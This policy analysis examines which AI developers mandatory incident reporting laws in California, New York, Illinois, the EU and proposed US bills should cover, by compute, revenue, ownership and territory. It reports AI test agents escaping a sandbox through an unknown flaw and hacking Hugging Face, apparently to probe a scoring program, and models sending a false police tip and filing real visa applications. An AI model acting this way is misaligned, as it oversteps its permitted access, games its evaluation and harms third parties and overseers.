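# Which AI developers a mandatory safety incident reporting duty should cover, including private and foreign firms

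## What a reporting duty is and what decides whom it covers

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident reporting duty legally requires a model's developer to notify a public authority within a set time when something goes seriously wrong with the model. For example, thieves may copy the model, the developer may lose control of it, or it may contribute to deaths. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with such a duty, the European Union imposes one on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and members of the US Congress have proposed federal versions.

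None of these covers every developer. A university group that trains a small language model does not have to report to California, whatever happens to the model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, must report any "critical safety incident", the American term for a reportable event. The disputed cases lie in between. They include companies with vast computing power but hardly any revenue, companies that publish no accounts because they have no public shareholders, and companies based in another country whose models people download worldwide.

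### Discovering, notifying, amending

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, sets out a typical reporting procedure. Once a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, it has 72 hours to send a confidential report to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The report gives the date, why the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it arose from internal use, meaning the developer's own use of a model rather than a customer's. The developer can amend the report later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day.

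A shorter bill by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, gives developers seven days to report. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the first report only has to contain what the developer knows at the time, but the developer must send updates as material information comes in. That seems sensible, because the engineers who could write a full account in the first week also have to contain the damage.

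Under both bills, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, not from when it happens. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police department learned of it in early October. Nearly all of the delay came before any statutory deadline would have started to run. A reporting duty does little about incidents that a firm has not noticed, unless another rule requires the firm to look for them.

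### Why governments want the reports

Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and they have reasons to withhold bad news. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, base their case for a mandatory duty on this gap. They argue that reports of real events can settle disagreements about the technology that are partly factual and partly political, and can prepare officials for the next event. *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, in the Gladewater Mirror, reports that Moran's office justified the bill by saying the United States had no formal way to learn that something had gone wrong.

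A single report may describe a freak event. Hoefer expects many reports together to be more useful, because officials could see which safeguards fail repeatedly and which alarming test results rarely lead towards harm. He would include near misses, which are events that could easily have become incidents. Evaluators could use the reports to design tests, and insurers could use them to judge which precautions reduce risk.

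Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. A mandatory duty removes this disadvantage, but only among the firms it covers. Competitors outside the duty can still attract less scrutiny by staying silent, which is perhaps the best general argument for wide coverage.

However, reporting exposes developers to legal risk, because a candid report describes what failed and what the engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use against them. Moran's bill would make reports inadmissible in proceedings against the developer that filed them and bar governments from using the information to regulate that developer. The developer could still be held liable on evidence that others obtain independently. Reporting would also take staff time at small firms, though at present probably not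 much. According to Arnold and Llerena, existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Such light requirements weaken the case for exempting any firm on grounds of burden.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. For the test, it had built agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Its researchers had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in the public products, but they had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

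The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for datasets and open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). No one had told them to do this. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its own August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, understood that the agents were after the answers to the test. METR later found that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test's scoring program operated.

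Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own and said so publicly the next day. The first public notice therefore came from a company that a reporting duty on the models' developer would not have covered.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident at Hugging Face, though many people assumed it did. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories, three of which require actual harm. The qualifying harms range from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial loss was limited.

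That left the category for deception. To qualify, the model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must also do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions, but the public accounts available in July did not show whether they had concealed anything, and one could read the episode as agents using every available means to finish a task. The evaluation condition was easier to meet, since OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. The condition on catastrophic risk looked hardest to meet, because an intrusion with modest losses is far less serious than mass casualties.

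Arnold and Llerena object to the whole design. An official often cannot tell whether a model deceived anyone, or whether the risk has grown, until somebody has investigated, and the report is meant to start that investigation. A law that makes reporting depend on the answers requires the findings of an investigation before the report that should prompt it.

California's officials later took the narrow view too, saying that the incident did not meet the state's mandatory threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The brief also records that OpenAI notified EU authorities, though this does not by itself show that the company thought it had to. New York's law could not have applied because it takes effect only in January 2027.

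### The laws and bills in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the July escape as the kind of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if it causes no harm. The escape therefore looks reportable, although the bill does not define "loss of control". Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam thought the text insufficient, although he co-sponsored the bill, and pressed for added language on containment.

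In December 2026 the main instruments stood as follows.

| Instrument | Date | Reporting duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, with later amendments | 72 hours | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Critical safety incidents, on the same definition as California's | Law |
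| EU AI Act | 2024 | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | Duty in force since August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026; Trahan's outline of changes, 19 November | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if there is imminent danger to life | House bill; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | 25 June 2026 | 7 days, sooner for imminent or continuing danger | House bill, with the Energy and Commerce Committee |
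| White House demand | October 2026 | Immediate disclosure | No known sanctions; legal basis unclear |

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is also before Congress, and Anthropic has drafted its own bill, but neither is law. At the start of December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

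Neither House bill in the table has got far. LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, lists Moran as the only sponsor of the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), and shows six sponsors from both parties and a referral to two committees for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is now reworking the bill to widen its incident reporting and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so any version will have to be reintroduced.

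Trahan's outline of 19 November also changes the bill's preemption clause, the part that displaces state law, and so affects which developers are covered. The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in fields including incident reporting. Read literally, that would also exempt developers too small for the federal duty from any new state duty. Trahan now proposes what Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. States could then presumably require reports from developers that Congress had left out. Her office has not released the full text, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is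 more protective.

The White House demand is harder to classify. It followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test, told to fill in a practice form, had instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. A new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios through the Anadolu news agency, says the group called disclosure a national security duty, not a voluntary step. It also notes that the reporting specified no way to monitor compliance and no sanctions.

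Other federal measures of 2026 do not clearly supply the missing authority. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the president's June order on AI security set up a voluntary framework for government access to new models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Shortly after the October demand, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. Hoefer describes those practices as voluntary. Until the administration names a statute and a penalty, it is safer to treat the demand as strong political pressure than as a legal duty to report. Large American laboratories that want good relations with Washington will probably comply anyway, but developers without that interest have little reason to.

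### Two reasons why no report arrives

An authority may fail to receive a report because the event was not reportable or because the firm was not covered, and the two problems need different remedies. California received no report of the Hugging Face incident because of how SB 53 defines a reportable event. OpenAI is clearly the kind of developer that the law covers, so covering more firms would not have produced a report in July. A better definition of the event, however, would not require a report from a firm that the law does not cover.

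Much of the response since July has focused on defining which incidents count. GovAI recommends that reporting regimes cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The voluntary federal practices count a "control incident" whether or not it harms anyone outside the developer. These changes would close the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed, but they do not settle which developers must report. To decide that, a rule on coverage has to answer five questions, in roughly this order.

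1. Is the model covered? American laws mostly look at training compute, the amount of arithmetic that went into training. Moran's bill instead tells the Secretary of Commerce to set thresholds of capability or of some other kind.
2. Is the firm large enough? Legislators can reserve some or all duties for firms above a level of revenue or spending. Under the FRONTIER Act every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold, must report incidents, and size only determines who owes further duties such as audits.
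3. Does its legal form matter? A law could treat a listed company differently from one in private hands. The two House bills speak simply of an "entity", or a "person or entity".
4. Is it linked to the territory? The FRONTIER Act requires that the developer operate in interstate or foreign commerce, while the EU looks mainly at whether the developer has placed the model on its market.
5. Can the authority make it answer? Daily fines mean little to a firm with no staff, assets or customers within reach.

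For OpenAI in California, the answer to each of these questions is clearly yes. Suppose instead that a Singaporean company wholly owned by its founder trains a model just as large, earns nothing from it and posts the parameters online for anyone to download. Its agents then escape in the same way and break into an American firm. The company would meet a compute threshold and might meet a spending threshold, but it would not meet a revenue threshold. Its private ownership would matter only if the statute exempted private companies. Whether a free download from abroad counts as a link to California or the United States would depend on the statute's wording and on US constitutional limits. Even if the law applied, the company might have no one in the country to receive legal papers.

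If the answer to any question about the model, the firm or the territory is "no", the company has no duty to report. If those answers are all "yes" but the government lacks the power to compel a report, a company that stays silent breaks the law, and the government has to learn of the incident some other way.

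## Choosing developers by the model they train

Legislators who want reports only about the most dangerous models have to describe those models in advance. Danger is hard to measure, so most legislators have used training compute as a stand-in. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage when something goes wrong. Both links are loose, so a reporting duty based on compute can miss developers whose dangerous models took little compute to train and cover some whose models are harmless but were trained inefficiently.

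### Counting operations

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and has many possible uses, so a program that only forecasts the weather does not qualify, however much computing it took. New York copied this definition almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois uses the same figure, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, and so does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*.

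Developers usually adjust a model after its first training run, and the American definitions add the computing used for this to the original total. Developers may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Cooley points out that a model can therefore cross the threshold later, even if its first run stayed below it.

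SB 53 also covers a developer that has only begun a training run, if it intends to use enough computing power. An incident during that run is therefore at least arguably reportable, even before the run reaches 10²⁶ operations.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and less rigid. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", and developers of such models must report serious incidents. METR notes in a comparison of the four laws that the European AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold and bring in a model below it. The Act's recitals also count computing that the American texts do not mention, such as generating synthetic training data.

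Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training compute with a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter. The formula uses active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

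For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that its rules cover the model. California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it, because it reaches less than a fifth of their threshold.

To pass 10²⁶, the developer would need a further 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations. It could keep the model the same size and train on about 167 trillion tokens, or keep the same data and build a model with about 560 billion active parameters. Increasing both, to 240 billion active parameters and 70 trillion tokens, would also just pass the threshold. Reinforcement learning could also supply the extra operations, but only if the developer used about four and a half times as much computing on it as on the original run. The computing that customers later use to run the model does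 not count.

### Who is above each line

METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers subject to all four laws, which means they have passed the American threshold of 10²⁶, the higher of the two. Few other developers are likely to have passed it yet. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says "only a handful" of models exceed 10²⁶, and cites analysts' projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many more models exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, had identified over 30 by June 2025.

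Working out where a particular developer falls is harder because developers often keep the two figures in the formula secret. SB 53 requires a developer that releases a frontier model in California to publish a report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but the report does not have to include training compute. Working this out therefore depends heavily on what the developer chooses to disclose, as three models from 2024 show.

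| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, United States) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, China) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral, France) | 123 billion | Not published | Unknown | Only if it used more than about 13.6 trillion tokens | Almost certainly not |

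Meta and DeepSeek published both parameter and token counts, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Mistral published the parameter count but not the token count, and its model could fall on either side of the EU threshold. For closed models, including most of those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, outsiders usually have neither figure and have to estimate compute from the chips a developer is thought to own and how long it probably ran them. Such an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, which is enough to move a model estimated at 8 × 10²⁵ operations across a 10²⁶ threshold, but not one estimated at 5 × 10²⁶.

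The table also understates total training compute because it leaves out reinforcement learning and other later training, for which developers seldom publish compute figures. The developers have since replaced the models it lists. A regulator deciding today whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral has passed 10²⁶ operations would need current figures for each model from the company itself.

### Efficient models

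DeepSeek's place in the table shows the weakness of the method. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, listed DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model among the world's most capable models in March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which used about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a thirtieth of that set by the American one. R1's additional training would have had to use twice as much compute as V3 for the total to reach even the EU threshold.

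Training methods keep improving, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect any fixed threshold to need frequent revision. They add that developers have been shifting effort from training to inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. A model that runs for an hour on a problem may be more dangerous than its training compute suggests. Different kinds of models also use very different amounts of training compute, so one threshold cannot fit text, image and biology models equally well.

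Compute also doesn't measure how widely a model is used. A developer might train a large model and use it only in its own offices, while a much smaller model runs on millions of computers. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter for finding developers that may deserve closer attention, and should not be the only test.

### Models distilled from larger ones

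In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". The student can pick up much of the teacher's ability at a small fraction of the cost. Suppose training the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens. Training the student then takes 6 × 10²³ operations, less than one hundredth of the American threshold. Under the American definitions, a model's total compute includes its original training run and later modifications to the same model. The student is a new model with its own original run, so the teacher's compute does not count towards the student's total.

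New York's legislators at first addressed this problem. According to a client alert on JD Supra, the RAISE Act of December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million. The $5 million threshold would have exempted students and hobbyists, who rarely spend that much, but covered a company that set out to copy a frontier model.

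The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the original article, and Cooley confirms that the March 2026 amendment removed both the distillation clause and the dollar test. The main aim was to bring New York into line with California, which has no distillation clause. The change makes compliance simpler for companies working in both states. It also means that no American law in force or due to take effect covers a model because of what it was distilled from.

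### Firms that modify someone else's model

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and uses another 10²² to remove its refusals. The result is still a frontier model under SB 53, because the count includes the original training run. It is less clear whether the company is a frontier developer. SB 53 reserves that term for a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. On the more natural reading, the company would have to do that computing itself, and it did less than one ten-thousandth of the total.

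The other American texts are less precise. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB0315* describes a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", but does not specify whose computing power it must be. The FRONTIER Act has similar wording. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them, which suggests that practising lawyers consider the question unsettled.

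If the firm that modifies a model has no duty to report, the original developer may still have one, since SB 53 requires it to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". But that developer may never hear of the incident, and it could argue that an altered copy on another firm's machines is no longer its model.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in the worked example, which took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that means more than 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A modifier that cannot find out the original figure may use a third of the legal threshold instead. This rule gives firms certainty, but it measures compute, and harmful changes can take very little of it. The company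 that removed the refusals in the example above would fall short of the one-third test by a factor of several thousand.

Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers anyone who substantially modifies a covered model in a way that, in the judgement of the Secretary of Commerce, "causes the model to meet a threshold". The Secretary could therefore consider what a change did, regardless of its cost. The drafting is awkward because a covered model has already met a threshold, so it is not obvious how a modification could cause it to meet one. A firm that removes the safeguards from an already dangerous model could argue that its change did not cause the model to meet a threshold.

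### Criteria for a good threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible criteria by what they measure: the developer (its number of employees, say), the money or compute used to build the model, the model's performance in tests, or its effect on the world, such as its number of users. They recommend starting from the purpose of the law. For example, staff numbers are a reasonable criterion for a rule meant to spare start-ups, but a rule about misuse of dangerous abilities should use tests of those abilities.

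They then ask when each measurement becomes available, whether people agree on how to take it, and whether anyone outside the company can check it. A developer can estimate training compute while budgeting, but it learns test results only after training and the number of users only after release. On outside checks, Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and many decided that they were not.

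Developers can tell early whether they will meet a compute threshold, and compute is fairly easy to measure. The firms that run data centres may be able to confirm a developer's total, but the public cannot. SB 53 turned much of this advice into law. It requires California's Department of Technology, in its yearly review of the definitions, to consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether others can verify it.

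Timing probably matters less for incident reporting than for other duties. A developer cannot easily apply safety rules to a training run that has finished, but it can start reporting incidents on the day it learns that it is covered. Tests that are applied later and are less clear-cut are therefore more usable for incident reporting than for duties such as rules on training data.

### Training cost

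California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a training-cost threshold of $100 million, and New York's original law combined the same sum with the compute threshold. A dollar figure is easier for the public to understand than 10²⁶ operations, but Bommasani and colleagues find training costs difficult to compare across developers. Some developers rent chips at market prices, others own them, and others get them from an investor at a discount.

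A cost threshold also depends on the price of computing, which changes. Suppose a chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 an hour and $97 million at $1.40. New York's original test required a run to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, so it would have excluded the cheaper run even though both produced the same model. Because a developer could have avoided the law by negotiating a lower price, New York lost little by dropping the cost requirement.

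### Designation by capability

Under Moran's bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do what the bill makes reportable, such as evading human oversight or attacking important software. A distilled or efficiently trained model with those abilities could qualify, regardless of its compute. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that, according to Moran's office, the Secretary would consult AI developers on the thresholds to avoid burdening the industry unnecessarily.

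This fits the purpose of the duty much better than counting operations does, but someone has to discover the capability first. If a small company's model unexpectedly turned out to be excellent at breaking into computers, the bill would require a covered developer to report that capability, but the company might not be covered until the Secretary learned of it. Whether it was covered sooner would depend on how the Secretary wrote the regulation. A rule covering every model that scores above a stated level on a stated test would bind the company as soon as it had the result, whereas a list of named firms would bind it only after an official added its name.

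Test results are also open to dispute. Bommasani and colleagues regard thresholds based on risk evaluations as promising, but say there is no agreement yet on which evaluations to trust. A company might also run few tests or run them badly. The Secretary could avoid these problems by adopting 10²⁶ after all, which the phrase "or other thresholds" permits. The president's June order on AI security similarly postponed the choice, leaving the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring.

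### Case-by-case designation in the EU

The EU combines a compute threshold with official judgement. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the AI Act also allows the regulator to consider a model's parameter count, dataset size, cost, energy use, capability test results, and reach, for which 10,000 registered business users is one marker. A panel of independent scientists can send the regulator a formal alert about a model that the threshold has missed.

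The power to designate models suits cases like DeepSeek-V3, which is well below the 10²⁵ threshold but could justify designation because of wide business use or strong test results. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than its compute implies. This approach leaves firms below the threshold uncertain, because they cannot tell from their training budget whether they will have to report. It also creates work for the regulator, which has to watch the market and defend its decisions. Firms below the threshold owe no reports until the regulator designates their models.

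An earlier US Senate bill included both elements in its definition. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) covered models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and were also either broadly capable or designed for fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber operations. This definition excludes large but harmless models, but it also excludes small dangerous ones because every covered model has to pass the compute test.

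A reporting duty should probably combine an automatic compute threshold with a power to designate models below it on evidence of capability, so that either one is enough to cover a developer. With an automatic threshold, the largest developers cannot argue about whether they are covered. The power to designate extends the duty to efficient and distilled models, provided the authority has staff who can spot them.

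### Raising the threshold but not lowering it

A threshold that suits 2026 will not suit 2030, but the FRONTIER Act lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security only "increase" its compute and financial thresholds, not lower them. The same section requires the official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, and it lists advances in algorithmic efficiency among the factors to weigh. Greater efficiency is mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold, since it lets developers build dangerous models with less compute. The official would have to consider such advances but could not lower the threshold in response.

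Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for some dangerous ability every year. A model with that ability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, when the first periodic review is due. That review only has to determine whether to raise the threshold. The Under Secretary could publish a finding that models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations are now dangerous, and then ask Congress to amend the law.

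The sponsors' explanation does not resolve the mismatch. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a power to raise the thresholds, "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk".

There is still a reasonable case for the restriction. If the projection of more than 200 models above 10²⁶ by 2030 is right, a fixed threshold will soon cover firms far behind the leaders, so somebody has to be able to raise it. Lowering it, however, would expose companies that Congress had not covered to penalties of up to $1 million a day, and Congress may prefer to make that decision itself. Firms planning a training run also want to know that the rules will not tighten halfway through.

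The bill already delays any change by at least 180 days and applies it only to later obligations. Legislators could address the last worry by using the same delay for a reduction. How much burden a lower threshold adds depends on the duty. Under the bill, one compute figure determines both who must report incidents and who must publish a report with each new model. Developers must also meet it before the audit duty for larger developers can apply. A lower threshold for incident reporting alone would require little of newly covered firms until something went wrong. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower that threshold while keeping control of the others.

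California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. The department may recommend a lower threshold, but only the legislature can adopt one. The legislature wrote in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risk in future and require another law.

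The AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission raise or lower the 10²⁵ figure as technology develops. Moran's bill would give the Secretary of Commerce similar freedom because it sets no figure.

### Smaller models and agents

Some researchers think the debate over where to set the compute threshold misses the more urgent risks. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto. It showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. A compute threshold near the present ones might not cover the models behind such a worm. Because the experiment was a demonstration that hurt nobody, it is evidence of what small models can do, but not of how often they do it.

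Matias and Zhang's second argument is that a threshold on training compute, however low, cannot cover firms that build agents without training a model. By early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and about half of the agents that people downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Most of those could act, for example by browsing the web or controlling a computer. The firm that builds such a tool often takes a model from elsewhere and gives it instructions, access and permission to act. Instead of training compute, Matias and Zhang would look at how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls, and would spread reporting duties along the chain of companies between the model and its users.

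Their account of New York's law is partly out of date, because the March amendment removed the definition they describe, which was based on money as well as computing. Their criticism applies more strongly to the amended law, which no longer covers distilled models.

Evidence on how firms discover incidents supports collecting reports from several companies. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe that signs of trouble are scattered among model developers, cloud providers and the firms that build applications, so nobody sees them all. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A model developer that relies on its own monitoring will miss some of what its customers notice.

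The objection to wide coverage is that it costs money and produces reports that nobody has time to read. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running mandatory cyber-incident reporting at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, will cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits probably exceed the cost. They warn that reporting systems in other fields have sometimes collected so much that important signals were lost, and recommend starting with a narrow set of harms. Compliance may also be poor. Even where reporting is compulsory, as with bad reactions to vaccines, some evidence suggests that many of those who should report do not. Thousands of small agent developers without legal departments would probably comply less often than four large laboratories.

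SB 53 requires frontier developers to report incidents involving their frontier models. They are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving their smaller models. Members of the public can also submit reports. Voluntary reporting places little burden on the state, but it leaves firms that report at a disadvantage to those that don't, which a mandatory duty is meant to remove.

Covering more developers need not produce many more reports if the definition of a reportable event stays strict, because a firm with no such event files nothing. Extending California's narrow definition to every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would add many firms but, in most years, perhaps no reports. The extra work would mainly be learning the rule and watching for incidents, and a competent developer of a model that size should already be watching for them.

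The objection is much stronger against a law that expands both the incidents that must be reported and the companies that must report them. If legislators require reports of near misses, as GovAI recommends, and also cover every company that sells an agent, the authority could receive thousands of reports of agents deleting the wrong file. Legislators could avoid this by requiring near-miss reports only from developers above a high compute threshold, who have the staff to investigate them. Smaller developers and agent companies would report only deaths, serious injuries and intrusions into other people's systems.

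## Choosing developers by revenue, spending and corporate group

Legislators can also select developers by their revenue, their spending on AI, or the revenue and spending of their whole corporate group. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act apply these financial tests in addition to the compute threshold, so a rich company that has never trained a frontier model has no duties under any of them. All three require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its size, and use the financial tests only to determine its other duties.

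### Who reports in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, requires "a frontier developer" to report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models, and the law defines that term only by compute. A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenues, including those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year, but the incident reporting duty does not depend on this threshold. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same structure and revenue figure.

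The further duties start above $500 million. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. It must add summaries of its risk assessments to the report it publishes with each new model. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. Smaller frontier developers publish a much shorter report with each model and have none of these other duties.

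Confusion about SB 53's revenue threshold began before the bill became law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that September, reproduces a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. The letter said the bill covered models above 10²⁶ operations "but only if" the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. The committee's summary correctly states that any frontier developer must report incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also correctly notes that some obligations apply whatever the developer's size.

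The penalties, however, depend on size. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones where "a large frontier developer" fails to report an incident. The Assembly committee describes SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation as also applying to large frontier developers. A developer with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue must therefore report incidents in both states but faces no civil penalty under either act if it doesn't. A state might still have a remedy under a more general law on business practices. The FRONTIER Act's penalty, by contrast, applies to any frontier developer.

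Illinois probably divides duties the same way, because its law shares California's compute threshold and definition of a critical safety incident, and the Office of Rep. Trahan groups all three state laws as closely related. These similarities are not proof, so a developer below $500 million should check the enacted text of SB 315 before assuming that it has the same duty there, or the same protection from penalties.

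### From $100 million to $500 million

An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The committee lists the increase to $500 million among changes made "to address opposition concerns". In the same round of changes, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed independent audits and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

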